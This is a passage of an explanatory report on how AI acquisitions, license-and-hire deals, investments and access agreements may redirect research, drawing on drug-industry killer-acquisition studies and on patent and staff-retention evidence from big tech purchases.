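# How acquisitions and partnerships steer which AI research directions get pursued

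## Deals, research directions and how one can change the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies buy startups, invest in one another and sign contracts for staff, technology and computing power. These deals can change what a research group studies by changing who owns it, who pays for it and which computers it can use.

In 2026, the startup Haize Labs, which did red teaming (attacking AI systems on purpose to find their faults) for the leading AI developers, sold to Beacon, a Toronto holding company. Its team now does applied research for the 45 software firms that Beacon owns, according to *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026). Another startup, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models. According to press reports relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire stayed independent that year and turned down OpenAI,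 the developer of ChatGPT, which had considered paying more than $5 billion for it.

Two cases are not enough to conclude that a sale redirects research and that independence preserves it. The teams differed before either company made its choice, and nobody can observe what Haize Labs would have done without a buyer.

### What changes hands

In a full acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its staff, technology and contracts. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported sum above $500 million, and Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $370 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reports in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the DeepMind team now builds Google's Gemini models and that Annapurna designs the chips Amazon offers for training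 and running AI. An acquisition's effects on research can therefore take a decade to appear.

A hiring-led acquisition, or "acquihire", has the same legal form, but the buyer wants the people more than the product. Haekens (2026) recalls in *Reverse Acquihires in AI* that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, once described all of Facebook's purchases this way. Outsiders often cannot tell which the buyer wanted more. When Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence in May 2026, it got both the startup's models for robots and a team that joined Meta's research division. Meta did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026).

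In a license-and-hire deal, or "reverse acquihire", the larger company hires the founders and key researchers, pays for a licence to the technology and leaves the startup as a separate company. Haekens counts five notable AI deals of this broad type in 2024 and 2025. Google, for example, paid the chatbot startup Character.AI $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired its two founders and 30 of its 130 employees. The money bought out the startup's investors and went partly to the staff who stayed, so the fee is a poor guide to how much Google meant to use the technology. A deal of this type can also split a research group. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license the coding technology of the startup Windsurf and hire its founders and core technical staff. Cognition, another AI startup, then bought the company, where 250 people remained. Competition authorities sometimes treat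 such a deal as a takeover, and the European Commission classed Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, as a merger in substance.

A minority investment gives the investor shares without control. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the investors. A stake's size can matter less than what comes with it. When Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, Scale's chief executive and a few of its top researchers moved to Meta.

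A computing partnership ties an investment to the use of the investor's cloud or chips. In January 2025 the FTC listed reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. In return, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. The contracts also gave the investors varying degrees of consultation rights, exclusivity, and access to the developers' intellectual property. All three investors build their own AI models, so each was funding a possible competitor.

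An access agreement can affect which questions a research group can answer in public, even if it leaves the group's ownership and budget unchanged. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates AI models. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of OpenAI's models, records of training and test runs, and some of the company's internal safety tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the final report. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

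One startup can be involved in several of these arrangements. Goodfire refused to be bought by OpenAI, has Anthropic as a shareholder, and is one of the four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Transluce, METR and Apollo Research. Goodfire is independent in the sense that no larger company owns it.

### How much research, and of what kind

Economists separate the rate of research, which is the total effort, from its direction, which is how people divide that effort among lines of work. A deal can change either one alone. For example, a laboratory might have 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety, until a buyer doubles the staff to 200 and puts 30 of them on safety. Safety research has then grown by half, but its share of the laboratory's effort has fallen from 20% to 15%. Someone who wants a particular safety problem solved could call the purchase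 good because more people now work on safety, while someone who believes that safety work has to keep pace with everything else could call it bad because safety's share has fallen.

Four research directions matter here. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research, which includes red teaming, aims to make them behave as intended and to find out when they do not. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Research on alternative architectures develops models or chips that differ from today's dominant design, which is the transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots) running on graphics processors or similar accelerators. Amazon's own AI chips do not count as an alternative because they are accelerators for much the same kind of model.

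These categories overlap because they sort research by different properties. Capabilities and safety are purposes, interpretability is a subject of study, and an alternative architecture is a type of design, so a single paper can fall under two or three of them.

Interpretability shows this best. The early case for it rested on safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped that it would explain the safety problems of existing models and help to anticipate those of future ones. The same knowledge is useful for building models. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, described how Goodfire had worked with Ai2's openly published tools for preference training, the stage at which a model learns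 from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. This use of interpretability is both safety and capabilities research, because it removes behaviour the developers did not want and offers a better way to train a model.

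Work-Bench, an investor in Goodfire, credits the company with using interpretability-informed training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A model that hallucinates less is both safer and easier to sell. Goodfire is open about this double purpose. Its announcement of a $150 million funding round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, presents interpretability as a way to edit models as well as understand them.

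The overlap between safety and capabilities research makes the effect of a deal harder to measure. Suppose a buyer keeps an interpretability team together but moves it from auditing finished models to improving training. The number of interpretability papers would stay the same even though the purpose of the work had changed. A sounder method is to label each paper by both subject and purpose, allowing some papers to be labeled both "safety" and "capabilities".

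### What would have happened without the deal

A change in research that follows a deal is not necessarily caused by it. The deal's effect is the difference between what the team and the rest of the field worked on afterward and what they would have worked on without the deal (the counterfactual).

Research teams also change direction for their own reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent the past year moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward problems whose solutions it could test directly. The team presented this as a judgement about which research would help most. Google had by then owned DeepMind for more than a decade. If a company had bought the team in early 2025, the same change would have come a few months after the purchase, and many observers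 would have blamed the buyer.

Buyers also choose their targets, and startups choose when to sell. A startup that is running out of money may have to either sell or close, and Haekens accepts that a hiring-led acquisition does no harm to innovation if the startup would otherwise have gone into liquidation. Such a deal should be compared with the team breaking up, so even a buyer who redirects half the work may have saved the other half. In other cases the new direction was visible before the sale. Haize Labs already ran a free programme for small businesses before Beacon, whose portfolio firms serve such customers, bought it.

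The counterfactual must also cover the field, because a deal can affect the field differently from the team. Suppose a buyer ends a project with ten researchers. The team's work stops, but if ten people elsewhere take up the problem because it is now vacant, the field loses some time and perhaps some know-how, while its direction stays about the same. If the buyer instead keeps all ten at work, other startups may abandon the problem to avoid competing with a much larger company. A study of the team alone would then show no effect, even though the field's direction had changed.

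The contract partly determines whether others can take up a dropped line of research. A non-exclusive licence, like the one Google took from Character.AI, lets the startup license its technology to others as well. A non-compete clause makes it harder to resume the research elsewhere, because it bars people from joining or founding a rival for a time. More than three quarters of the 616 acquisitions in an FTC study included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees. The study covered deals that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify the authorities in advance. These were technology acquisitions of all kinds, so the figure does not measure how common the clauses are in AI deals, but it suggests that the people best placed to restart a project have often been unable to do so immediately.

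Outside researchers also need access to suitable models and tools. Goodfire could trace behaviour to single training examples at Ai2 because Ai2 publishes its training tools. testingthewaters complains that nobody can tell whether some other Goodfire results, on how readable a network's individual units are, hold for the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are secret. If a line of research requires such models, an outside team may be unable to take over from the one that stopped.

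### Difference-in-differences

Researchers cannot observe what a team would have studied without a deal, but they can estimate it from similar teams that had no deal. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

Suppose that interpretability made up 40% of the papers from a set of AI teams in the two years before larger companies bought them, and 25% in the two years after. Among similar teams that nobody bought, the share went from 38% to 33% over the same years. The acquired teams' share fell by 15 percentage points, but a fall of 5 points took place without any purchase. The estimated effect of the deals is the difference between the two changes:

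(25 − 40) − (33 − 38) = −15 + 5 = −10 percentage points.

Because these figures are shares, the result concerns the direction of research. The same sum with numbers of papers would concern the rate.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the deals, the acquired teams' share would have changed by as much as the other teams' did. Economists call this parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' shares moved together in the years before the deals. This check helps, but it cannot rule out that buyers picked teams that were about to turn to other work.

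The estimate can also be wrong if the comparison group reacts to the deals. Suppose the independent teams would have dropped to 31% without any deals, but stayed at 33% because they took up work that the acquired teams had abandoned. The expected fall without deals would then be 7 points and the true effect on the acquired teams −8, so the estimate of −10 would be too large. The method can also miss effects on the whole field. If a wave of purchases led every team to leave interpretability at the same rate, both groups would fall together and the estimate would be zero. To detect such an effect, a researcher has to compare fields with many purchases to fields with few.

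The method also needs many cases. Drug development and software patents offer hundreds or thousands, but five license-and-hire deals are a very small sample. Much of the evidence for AI therefore has to come from individual cases, where it helps to know in advance what each explanation predicts.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it predicts for the target's research |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an overlapping project ("killer acquisition") | The buyer shuts down work that would compete with its own product | Competing projects stop soon after the deal; unrelated ones continue |
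| Neglect or dispersal ("slack acquisition") | The buyer has no plan to suppress the technology but underuses it, or spreads the staff over other projects | Work slows and the team scatters, whether or not it competed with the buyer |
| Suiting a future buyer | Founders choose projects that a likely buyer would want | The direction changes before any deal, and perhaps without one |
| Changing what pays | The deal alters which research brings the most profit | Effort moves gradually toward the better-paid line, possibly in other firms too |
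| Setting contract terms | The contract requires or forbids certain chips, models, uses or publications | Changes match the terms closely and ease when the terms lapse |

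## When a buyer stops the project it bought: evidence from drug development

The best evidence on buyers who end overlapping projects comes from drug development, where researchers can follow a project from one owner to the next. In one well-known case, Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The FTC argued in a complaint that the purchase had removed an early challenge to the monopoly. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) begins with this case and estimates how often such purchases happen.

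*Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some economists and competition lawyers use "killer acquisition" to mean buying a company to discontinue its product, while others use it to mean buying a competitor to remove competitive pressure, which can happen even if the product stays on sale. This section uses only the narrower meaning, in which the buyer ends the project.

### Why a company would buy a project to shelve it

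Suppose a startup is developing a drug with a 50% chance of success. Finishing it will cost another $20 million, and a successful drug would earn the startup $60 million. An incumbent, meaning a company already in the market, earns $100 million from its existing drug. It would earn $130 million if it owned both drugs, but only $60 million if it had to compete with the startup's.

The startup expects to earn 0.5 × 60 = 30 by continuing, which exceeds the cost of 20, so it continues. The incumbent would gain only 130 − 100 = 30 from the same success, because the new drug would take many of its sales from the old one. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is less than the cost of 20, so it would stop the project if it owned it. Economists call this weaker incentive the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

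The replacement effect explains why the incumbent would stop a project it owned. The incumbent buys the project in the first place to avoid a rival. If the startup stays independent, the incumbent has an even chance of earning 60 instead of 100, so its expected profit is 80. Buying and shelving the project keeps the profit at 100, an expected saving of 20. Staying independent is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to the startup. Any price between 10 and 20 therefore leaves both companies better off, but patients lose an even chance of getting the drug.

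Ownership decides whether the work continues only if the remaining cost is between 15 and 30. Below 15, the incumbent would finish the drug too, and above 30, even the startup would give up. Large drug companies also often have more experience with trials and regulators. If that experience raised the chance of success above two thirds, the incumbent would find the project worth its cost of 20.

Cunningham and colleagues derive two further predictions from a general version of this model. An incumbent with many competitors has less reason to shelve a project, because much of the new drug's sales would come from the other companies. An incumbent whose patent is about to expire also has less reason, because cheap copies will soon leave the old drug with little profit to protect.

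### What happened to 16,000 drug projects

To test the model, Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that tracks drug projects from early research to launch or abandonment. Their sample contains 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. Of these projects, 22% were started by a company that another company later bought.

In this study, an acquired project counts as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class (the disease it treats) with the same mechanism of action (the biological process by which it works). For example, two drugs that lower blood pressure by blocking calcium channels overlap. The definition is deliberately narrow because drugs that treat the same disease in different ways may suit different patients or be taken together. Even so, nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with one of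 the buyer's drugs or projects.

The main analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison with an extra step. For each project and year, the authors recorded whether there was any sign of development, such as a new trial or a patent application. They then estimated this equation:

Development = β (Acquired × After × Overlap) + γ₁ (Acquired × After) + γ₂ (Acquired × Overlap) + γ₃ Acquired + controls + error

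Each variable in brackets is either 1 or 0. The coefficient γ₁ measures how development changes after a purchase of any kind, and β measures the additional change when the buyer has an overlapping drug. The controls limit the comparison to drugs of the same age, disease and mechanism, and remove any fixed differences between projects.

The estimate of β was −4.1 percentage points. Projects with a non-overlapping buyer had a 17.5% chance of showing development in a given year, and those with an overlapping buyer had a 13.4% chance, which is 23.4% lower. The two groups had not differed significantly in the three years before the purchase, as the method requires. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the data are also consistent with a true effect of less than half a point or of almost 8 points.

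Most of the gap came from projects that stopped immediately. Among projects with non-overlapping buyers, about 71% showed no development after the deal. The figure for overlapping buyers was 14.9 percentage points (20.9%) higher. Projects that did continue developed at about the same rate in both groups, so overlapping buyers do not seem to have merely slowed the work down. Because most acquired drug projects stop regardless of who buys them, the end of a single project is weak evidence of the buyer's motive.

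The results support the prediction about competition. In markets with few similar drugs on sale, development of overlapping projects fell by 6.5 points, while in more crowded markets it did not fall significantly. The evidence on patents is weaker. Overlapping projects did better when the buyer's own patent had less than five years left, but the sample was small and the result was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

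Two other findings suggest that some buyers stopped projects on purpose. Companies were much more likely to buy projects that overlapped with their own, although this effect shrank by about two thirds when buyers were compared with equally large companies. Purchases of overlapping projects, but not of other projects, also clustered just below the value at which US law requires companies to notify the authorities before a deal. Of all the drugs in deals up to 5% below this threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above it. There was no such jump at an invented lower threshold, so the small difference in price probably does not explain the result.

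To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, the authors assumed that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. In one kind the buyer always ends the project, and in the other the project has the same 17.5% yearly chance of development as a project with a non-overlapping buyer. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then

13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%, so n = 23.4%.

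Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of the total, and 23.4% of those is 5.3% of all purchases. Using projects that nobody bought as the benchmark instead gives 7.4%. These two estimates correspond to 46 and 63 acquisitions a year. A third calculation, based only on immediate terminations, gives 29 a year, or about 3.4%. "Killer Acquisitions" describes its figures as lower bounds, since some killer acquisitions may not end the project at once. All the figures are inferred statistically from groups of deals, so they do not identify any particular deal as a killer acquisition.

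### Other reasons for stopping

A buyer may end an overlapping project for reasons unrelated to competition. For example, it may buy a company with several projects and keep only the best. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had only one drug when they were bought. The effect of overlap was larger among these companies, at 12.1 points.

A second possibility is that the buyer wanted the technology or the staff for other work. If it reused the technology, its later drugs should resemble the acquired one more closely than its earlier drugs did. The similarity in chemical structure showed practically no change, and buyers did not cite the acquired patents more often after the deal. Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired companies moved to the buyer. They filed about 30% fewer patents in the five years after the deal than in the five years before, while the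 output of those who went elsewhere fell by less than 10%. The data did not link individual inventors to the cancelled projects, so these figures describe the acquired companies as a whole.

The low share of inventors who stayed is not by itself evidence of suppression. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) gives two ordinary reasons for letting inventors go: their skills may duplicate those of the buyer's own staff, or the buyer may be leaving the research area. But the low share does make it less likely that buyers acquired companies mainly to hire their inventors.

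Buyers might also have picked up failing projects cheaply to salvage something from them. If so, development should have slowed before the purchase, and overlapping targets should have cost less. Cunningham and colleagues found neither, although they had prices for only some of the deals.

The most persistent objection is that a company with a similar drug may simply recognise sooner that the new one will fail. The economic consultancy EI argues this in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Such a buyer would end more projects early and still bring just as many drugs to market, so EI considers launches a better measure than development activity. The test on single-drug companies does not settle this, because an expert buyer could spot a drug that would fail whether or not the seller had others. The results on competition are more helpful. An expert buyer should spot failures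 just as well in a crowded market, yet the extra terminations appeared only where there were few competitors. The low launch rate below the reporting threshold also fits the killer-acquisition explanation, but that comparison includes purchases where the buyer had no similar drug.

### Why the effect on welfare is ambiguous

In the model, killer acquisitions always hurt patients, who have fewer drugs to choose from and pay higher prices. But Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether society as a whole is worse off, because their model starts with a project that already exists. In reality, someone has to start the project, and may do so only because they might be able to sell it. In the example, a startup that expects to sell for 15 has more reason to begin than one that expects to earn 10 by staying independent. If this leads to many new projects and incumbents shelve only some of them,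 patients could end up with more drugs. The size of this benefit depends on how much of the incumbent's saving goes to the founders and how strongly founders respond to it.

The extra projects may not be the most valuable ones. An incumbent pays most to remove a close substitute for its own drug, so founders who hope for a sale have a reason to develop near-copies instead of something new. Total research could then rise while its direction gets worse. "Killer Acquisitions" does not measure these effects, but it expresses doubt that allowing such deals is the best way to encourage new research.

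### Later studies of drug deals

The European Commission commissioned *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a report led by the economic consultancy Lear. It examined drug industry deals from between 2014 and 2018 one by one to look for killer acquisitions. The deals included licences and research agreements as well as acquisitions.

The team used databases of deals and clinical trials to find pairs of projects whose target diseases and mechanisms were the same or closely related. They counted a project as discontinued if a trial register recorded its end or if it was inactive for at least two years with no later development. They then removed cases with an apparent technical or clinical explanation, such as difficulty recruiting patients, and checked many of the rest by hand with help from drug-industry experts.

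| Stage of the Lear study | Deals remaining |
|---|---|
| All deals found | 6,315 |
| Enough information about what the deal covered | 3,193 |
| Involved overlapping projects | 240 |
| At least one overlapping project then stopped | 183 |
| No apparent technical or clinical reason | 92 |
| Not cleared by the manual checks | 89 |

The 89 remaining deals are 37% of those with overlapping projects. Buccirossi and colleagues say these deals deserve further scrutiny, but do not claim that any of them was a killer acquisition. They manually checked only about half of the 92 deals, and for most of the projects they examined, public information could neither confirm nor rule out a killer acquisition. Their attempt to train a statistical model to recognise suspicious deals in advance was also inconclusive. They concluded that an authority would need a company's internal documents to settle a case.

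Among mergers and acquisitions alone, 19 of 490 deals (3.8%) involved a stop with no apparent technical or clinical reason. This is close to the 3.4% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated from immediate terminations. But the Lear figure is a count of suspicious deals, some of which may be innocent, while the earlier one is an estimate of how many more projects stopped than would have without overlap. The Lear team also counted cases in which the buyer dropped its own drug and kept the acquired one.

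Of the 89 deals, only 17 were mergers or acquisitions, while 37 were research agreements and 26 were licences, so a study limited to purchases of whole companies could miss many possible cases. Like those in the American data, the suspicious acquisitions tended to occur in markets with few competing drugs.

Some later work is more favourable to acquisitions. In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), who work for a consultancy, found that acquired drug projects in the United States were more likely to reach the market than projects that nobody bought. This comparison favours acquired projects, because a project has to survive long enough for someone to buy it. A second comparison, only among small companies that were acquired, reduces this problem. Their projects were more likely to reach the market when the buyer was large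 than when it was small, perhaps because large companies can pay for late trials and know how to get a drug approved. Both these findings and the earlier result can hold, because most purchases involve no overlap, so acquisitions could help the average project even if some buyers shelve a competing one.

Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, challenge the idea that overlap is the main danger. They followed 1,345 diabetes projects between 1997 and 2017, of which 144 changed owners. They counted projects as close in the product market if they shared a mechanism of action, and close in technology if the texts of their patents were unusually similar.

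Among early-stage projects, the worst results came from buyers with no previous diabetes research. They ended more projects than expected without a sale, and the projects they bought led to fewer new patents. The replacement effect cannot explain this, because these buyers had no diabetes drug to protect. The best results came from companies that already sold diabetes drugs and bought projects close to their own in both product and technology. They ended fewer projects than expected, and both their own and the acquired projects led to more new patents.

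These findings do not refute Cunningham and colleagues, who included overlap with drugs that the buyer already sold. Malek and colleagues mostly observed overlap between projects still in development, and only two of the acquired projects in their data were directly comparable with those in the earlier study. But their results show that a buyer may continue a project because it is close to its own work, and that a buyer without relevant knowledge may end a project even when it has nothing to gain.

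### Does the result carry over to AI?

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that killer acquisitions also occur outside the drug industry, and suggest looking at the many startups that large technology companies buy. They warn that such research would be difficult because patents give weaker protection, staff play a greater role and data are lacking. All three problems apply to AI.

The most basic of these is the lack of data. US rules require drug companies to disclose the milestones of their clinical trials, whereas an AI company can usually start or end a line of research without telling anyone. Even for drugs, companies had reported the end of only 14% of projects, and Cunningham and colleagues had to infer the rest from inactivity. That inference is riskier in AI, where a team that has stopped publishing may be doing the same work in secret. The Lear team proposed a register of drug deals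 to make such cases easier to find. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), the register would list overlaps in disease and mechanism and require regular updates on whether development continues. An AI register would first need a workable definition of overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues count two drugs as overlapping only if they treat the same disease by the same mechanism. For a model architecture, the equivalent of the disease is the model's use, such as writing software, and the equivalent of the mechanism is its design. An alternative architecture differs in design from the transformer by definition, so under this test it would never overlap with a transformer developer's products, even if it threatened to take all their customers. A better test would be whether the two systems compete for the same uses. The narrow definition may have missed some competitors among drugs too. Development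 also fell after purchases that Cunningham and colleagues had classified as non-overlapping, but the fall was no longer significant once they excluded drugs for the same disease with a different mechanism.

Whether a buyer continues a project also depends on what the buyer sells. Suppose a new architecture halves the cost of running a chatbot. A company that sells chatbots has a good reason to continue the research, because it could adopt the design, keep its customers and save money. A company that sells chips might see the architecture as a threat, because each chatbot would need fewer chips. The replacement effect could then lead the chip company to shelve the architecture, even though it sells no model of its own.

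A safety method such as red teaming overlaps with the buyer's business in the same sense if both companies sell it to the same customers. A buyer that does red teaming only for its own models has no such sales to lose. It might still cut the acquired team to avoid paying for the same work twice, but that would not be a killer acquisition. Many safety methods also make the buyer's main product more valuable. If interpretability research halves a chatbot's false statements, a company with millions of users may gain more from it than a startup could, which is the reverse of the replacement effect.

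A test that reveals faults in the buyer's own models is a harder case. The buyer may have a reason to stop the work or keep it private, because publishing the results could reduce sales or delay a release. But the test does not compete with any of the buyer's products, so a study that only compared overlapping with non-overlapping purchases would miss this motive. Anyone who applies the drug method to AI papers would have to record such conflicts of interest separately.

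The model also applies only if much of a project's cost still lies ahead, as is normal for drugs. Al-Chanati and colleagues cite an estimate that the late, large-scale trials known as Phase III cost $255 million on average, ten times as much as the first trials in people. A software tool for testing AI models may need little more money once a prototype works, so even a buyer with a competing tool has little reason to abandon it. A new chip or architecture is more like a drug halfway through its trials, because the chip still has to go into production and the architecture may need a very large training run before anyone knows whether it can compete.

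Shelving a project is also worthwhile only if nobody else takes it up. A patent lets a drug company stop others from making the same molecule. AI deals often give the buyer less control, as Google's non-exclusive licence from Character.AI did. When checking licences manually, the Lear team focused on exclusive ones because a company with a non-exclusive licence can hardly end a project on its own.

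In the earlier example, the incumbent's expected saving was 20 on the assumption that the idea would disappear with the startup's project. If there is instead a probability q that another team takes up the idea after the purchase, with the same even chance of success, the expected saving falls to 20 × (1 − q). The startup still wants at least 10, so buying the project to shelve it makes sense only if q is below one half.

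In the drug data, q was probably low, because Cunningham and colleagues found no increase in development by companies that had not been acquired. In AI, q is high for a published safety method that works on openly available models, and low for a method that requires a leading company's private models or for an architecture whose advantages appear only in very large training runs. Non-compete clauses can reduce q further.

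The drug researchers' test for redeployment is harder to apply to AI deals. In the drug data, only 22% of inventors moved to the buyer, which suggested that hiring was not the main purpose. Google hired a similar share of Character.AI's employees, yet hiring was a main purpose of that deal. For AI deals, it is more informative to know which researchers moved and what they worked on afterward.

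## What becomes of startup technology inside large technology companies

When a large technology company buys a startup, it often discontinues the startup's product. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (De Barsy and Gautier, 2024) cites one count in which Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped supplying, maintaining or upgrading 60% of the products they acquired, and another in which they discontinued about half of the apps they acquired. The research behind a discontinued product can still continue, because the buyer can build the same method into its own products.

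Several researchers have therefore followed the technology itself, mostly through patents. The buyer may develop it further or leave it unused, and staff who leave may take it to other companies. All three outcomes can happen to the same startup.

### Patenting in the fields where large companies buy

*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) studied about 1,200 startups that Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm bought. It grouped US patents by the technology classes that patent offices use, keeping the 1,289 classes in physics and electricity, where most digital inventions fall. In 303 of these classes, at least one of the eight companies had bought a startup with patents, and there was more than one such purchase in most of the 303.

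The buyers usually knew the field. Intel already held patents in 167 of the 177 classes where it made a first purchase, and Microsoft in 98 of 103. If large technology companies bought startups mainly to shut down competing research, patenting in these classes should have declined.

To find out, Ederer and colleagues used an event study, which lines up all the classes by the year of their first purchase and follows patenting before and after it. Patenting was already rising before the companies arrived. In the year before the first purchase, the number of patents grew by 9% on average, while it shrank by 3% in classes without purchases. A plain comparison would credit the deals with growth that had started earlier. The authors therefore paired 275 of the classes with classes of similar size and recent growth where none of the eight companies had bought a startup. Each paired class received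 its partner's purchase year as a fictitious date. They then estimated

Patents = class effect + year effect + Σ νₛ (s years from the date) + Σ τₛ (s years from the date × class with a real purchase) + error

The model uses a nearly logarithmic scale for the number of patents. The coefficients νₛ capture changes that both groups share, and τₛ measures how much classes with a real purchase differ from their partners s years before or after the purchase.

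The result depended on whether more purchases followed. In a simpler before-and-after analysis, patenting rose by roughly 42% (0.35 on the logarithmic scale) after a first purchase that was followed by others. After a first purchase that remained the only one, patenting fell by an estimated 14% or so (−0.15), a change that could easily be due to chance. Patenting also did not rise relative to the paired classes after the last purchase in a class.

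This does not show that repeated purchases stimulate research, because the comparison sorts classes by something that happened after the first deal. Large companies will probably keep buying startups in a field that is growing for its own reasons and stop if it cools, so the same pattern could appear even if the deals had no effect. Ederer and colleagues accept that buyers may know in advance which fields are about to grow. Their results are good evidence that these purchases do not usually shut a field down, but much weaker evidence that they make it grow.

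Growth in research can also hide a change in who controls a field. Even as research increased, the eight companies' combined share of the patents in a class rose with each further purchase, both because they bought patents and because they filed their own.

### Who builds on the acquired patents

A patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so later citations roughly show who is using a technology. In the patent classes that Ederer and colleagues studied, the average patent received 0.80 citations a year. The startups' patents already received about 0.5 more than others before the purchase. Afterward they gained another 1.13 a year, which roughly doubled their earlier rate. Without the buyer's own citations the gain was 0.85, so about three quarters of it came from other companies. Counting related patents on the same invention together reduced the gain to 0.43 citations a year,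 but it was still clear.

When a large company bought more than one startup in a class, the first gained 1.7 more citations a year than those bought later.

The evidence that the purchase caused the gain depends partly on how one dates citations. Citations to the startups' patents were already climbing in the five years before the deal if each is dated to when the later inventor applied for a patent, but they showed no unusual rise in the last three years before the deal if each is dated to when the later patent was granted. Ederer and colleagues suspect that applicants and examiners added many of the seemingly pre-deal citations to pending applications after the purchase had drawn attention to the startup. They concede that a sceptic could attribute the gain partly to the purchase and partly to buyers' skill at picking patents whose citations were already rising.

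De Barsy and Gautier tracked citations to 541 patents from 80 startups that the five largest platforms had bought, from nine months before each deal to three years after it. Citations by the buyers rose to more than 50% above their level at the time of purchase, but began to fall after about a year and a half. Citations by other companies also rose by up to 50%, and kept rising for two and a half years. This suggests that the technology was still useful when the buyers began citing it less.

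The same study also compares "core" technologies, in fields where the buyer already held at least 1% of the patents, with "peripheral" ones, in all other fields. The early boost came mainly from peripheral technologies, and the later decline mainly from core ones. De Barsy and Gautier suggest that buyers shelve startups' technologies that had threatened their own. But the two groups did not differ significantly in any single quarter, and buyers may also drop core technologies simply because their own teams in the field prefer to continue with their own version.

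These figures exclude the most neglected patents, those that the buyer never cited during the period. By mid-2017, the platforms had cited patents from only 143 of the 252 startups with patents, although some of the 252 had not yet been bought. The temporary boost was therefore measured only for technologies in which the buyer took at least some interest.

### What departing staff take with them

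Ederer and colleagues also traced employees of 606 of the startups through public CVs, mostly from LinkedIn. Almost 40% left within a year of the purchase, more than half within three years, and about two thirds within five. Of the eight buyers, Apple kept the largest share of employees after three years (56%) and Microsoft the smallest (44%).

Many of these people would have changed jobs anyway, so a fairer measure compares them with the buyer's own employees who had started their jobs in the same year. After three years, the share of startup staff still at the company was 44 percentage points lower than the share of comparable employees at Facebook, 38 points lower at Google, and only 5 points lower at Cisco. Most departures from the startups Cisco bought were therefore ordinary turnover.

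Startups that lost more employees after being acquired gained more citations to their patents. At average retention (45% after three years), a startup's patents gained 0.91 citations a year, roughly 0.3 more than at the highest retention in the data (about 85%). Ederer and colleagues think this is because people who leave carry their knowledge out of the buyer and build on their earlier work at new employers or companies they start.

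The evidence that departing staff spread a startup's technology to other companies is indirect. The estimate is statistically weak in the analysis that best controls for differences between patents, and the paper does not check whether former employees wrote the patents that cited the startup. Startups that kept more of their staff also had more-cited patents before the deal, so they differed in more than retention. For example, a buyer may try hardest to keep a team whose technology fits its own systems but is of little use to others. Other companies would then cite that technology less even if departing staff spread nothing.

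If half of a startup's researchers leave after it is sold, the buyer may have wasted its money, but the field may gain several new groups that know the startup's technique. Non-compete clauses can keep these groups from forming, or delay them.

### Why acquired firms file fewer patents

Studies that count the acquired firm's own patents have found less encouraging results. *Being acquired and innovation* (Alezra and Berquier, 2024) compares 4,244 acquired firms, each paired with a firm that had not been acquired. The firms in each pair were in the same industry, were founded at about the same time, and had filed similar numbers of patents in the three years before the deal. The sample includes buyers of all kinds, and the five largest platforms made only a small fraction of the acquisitions.

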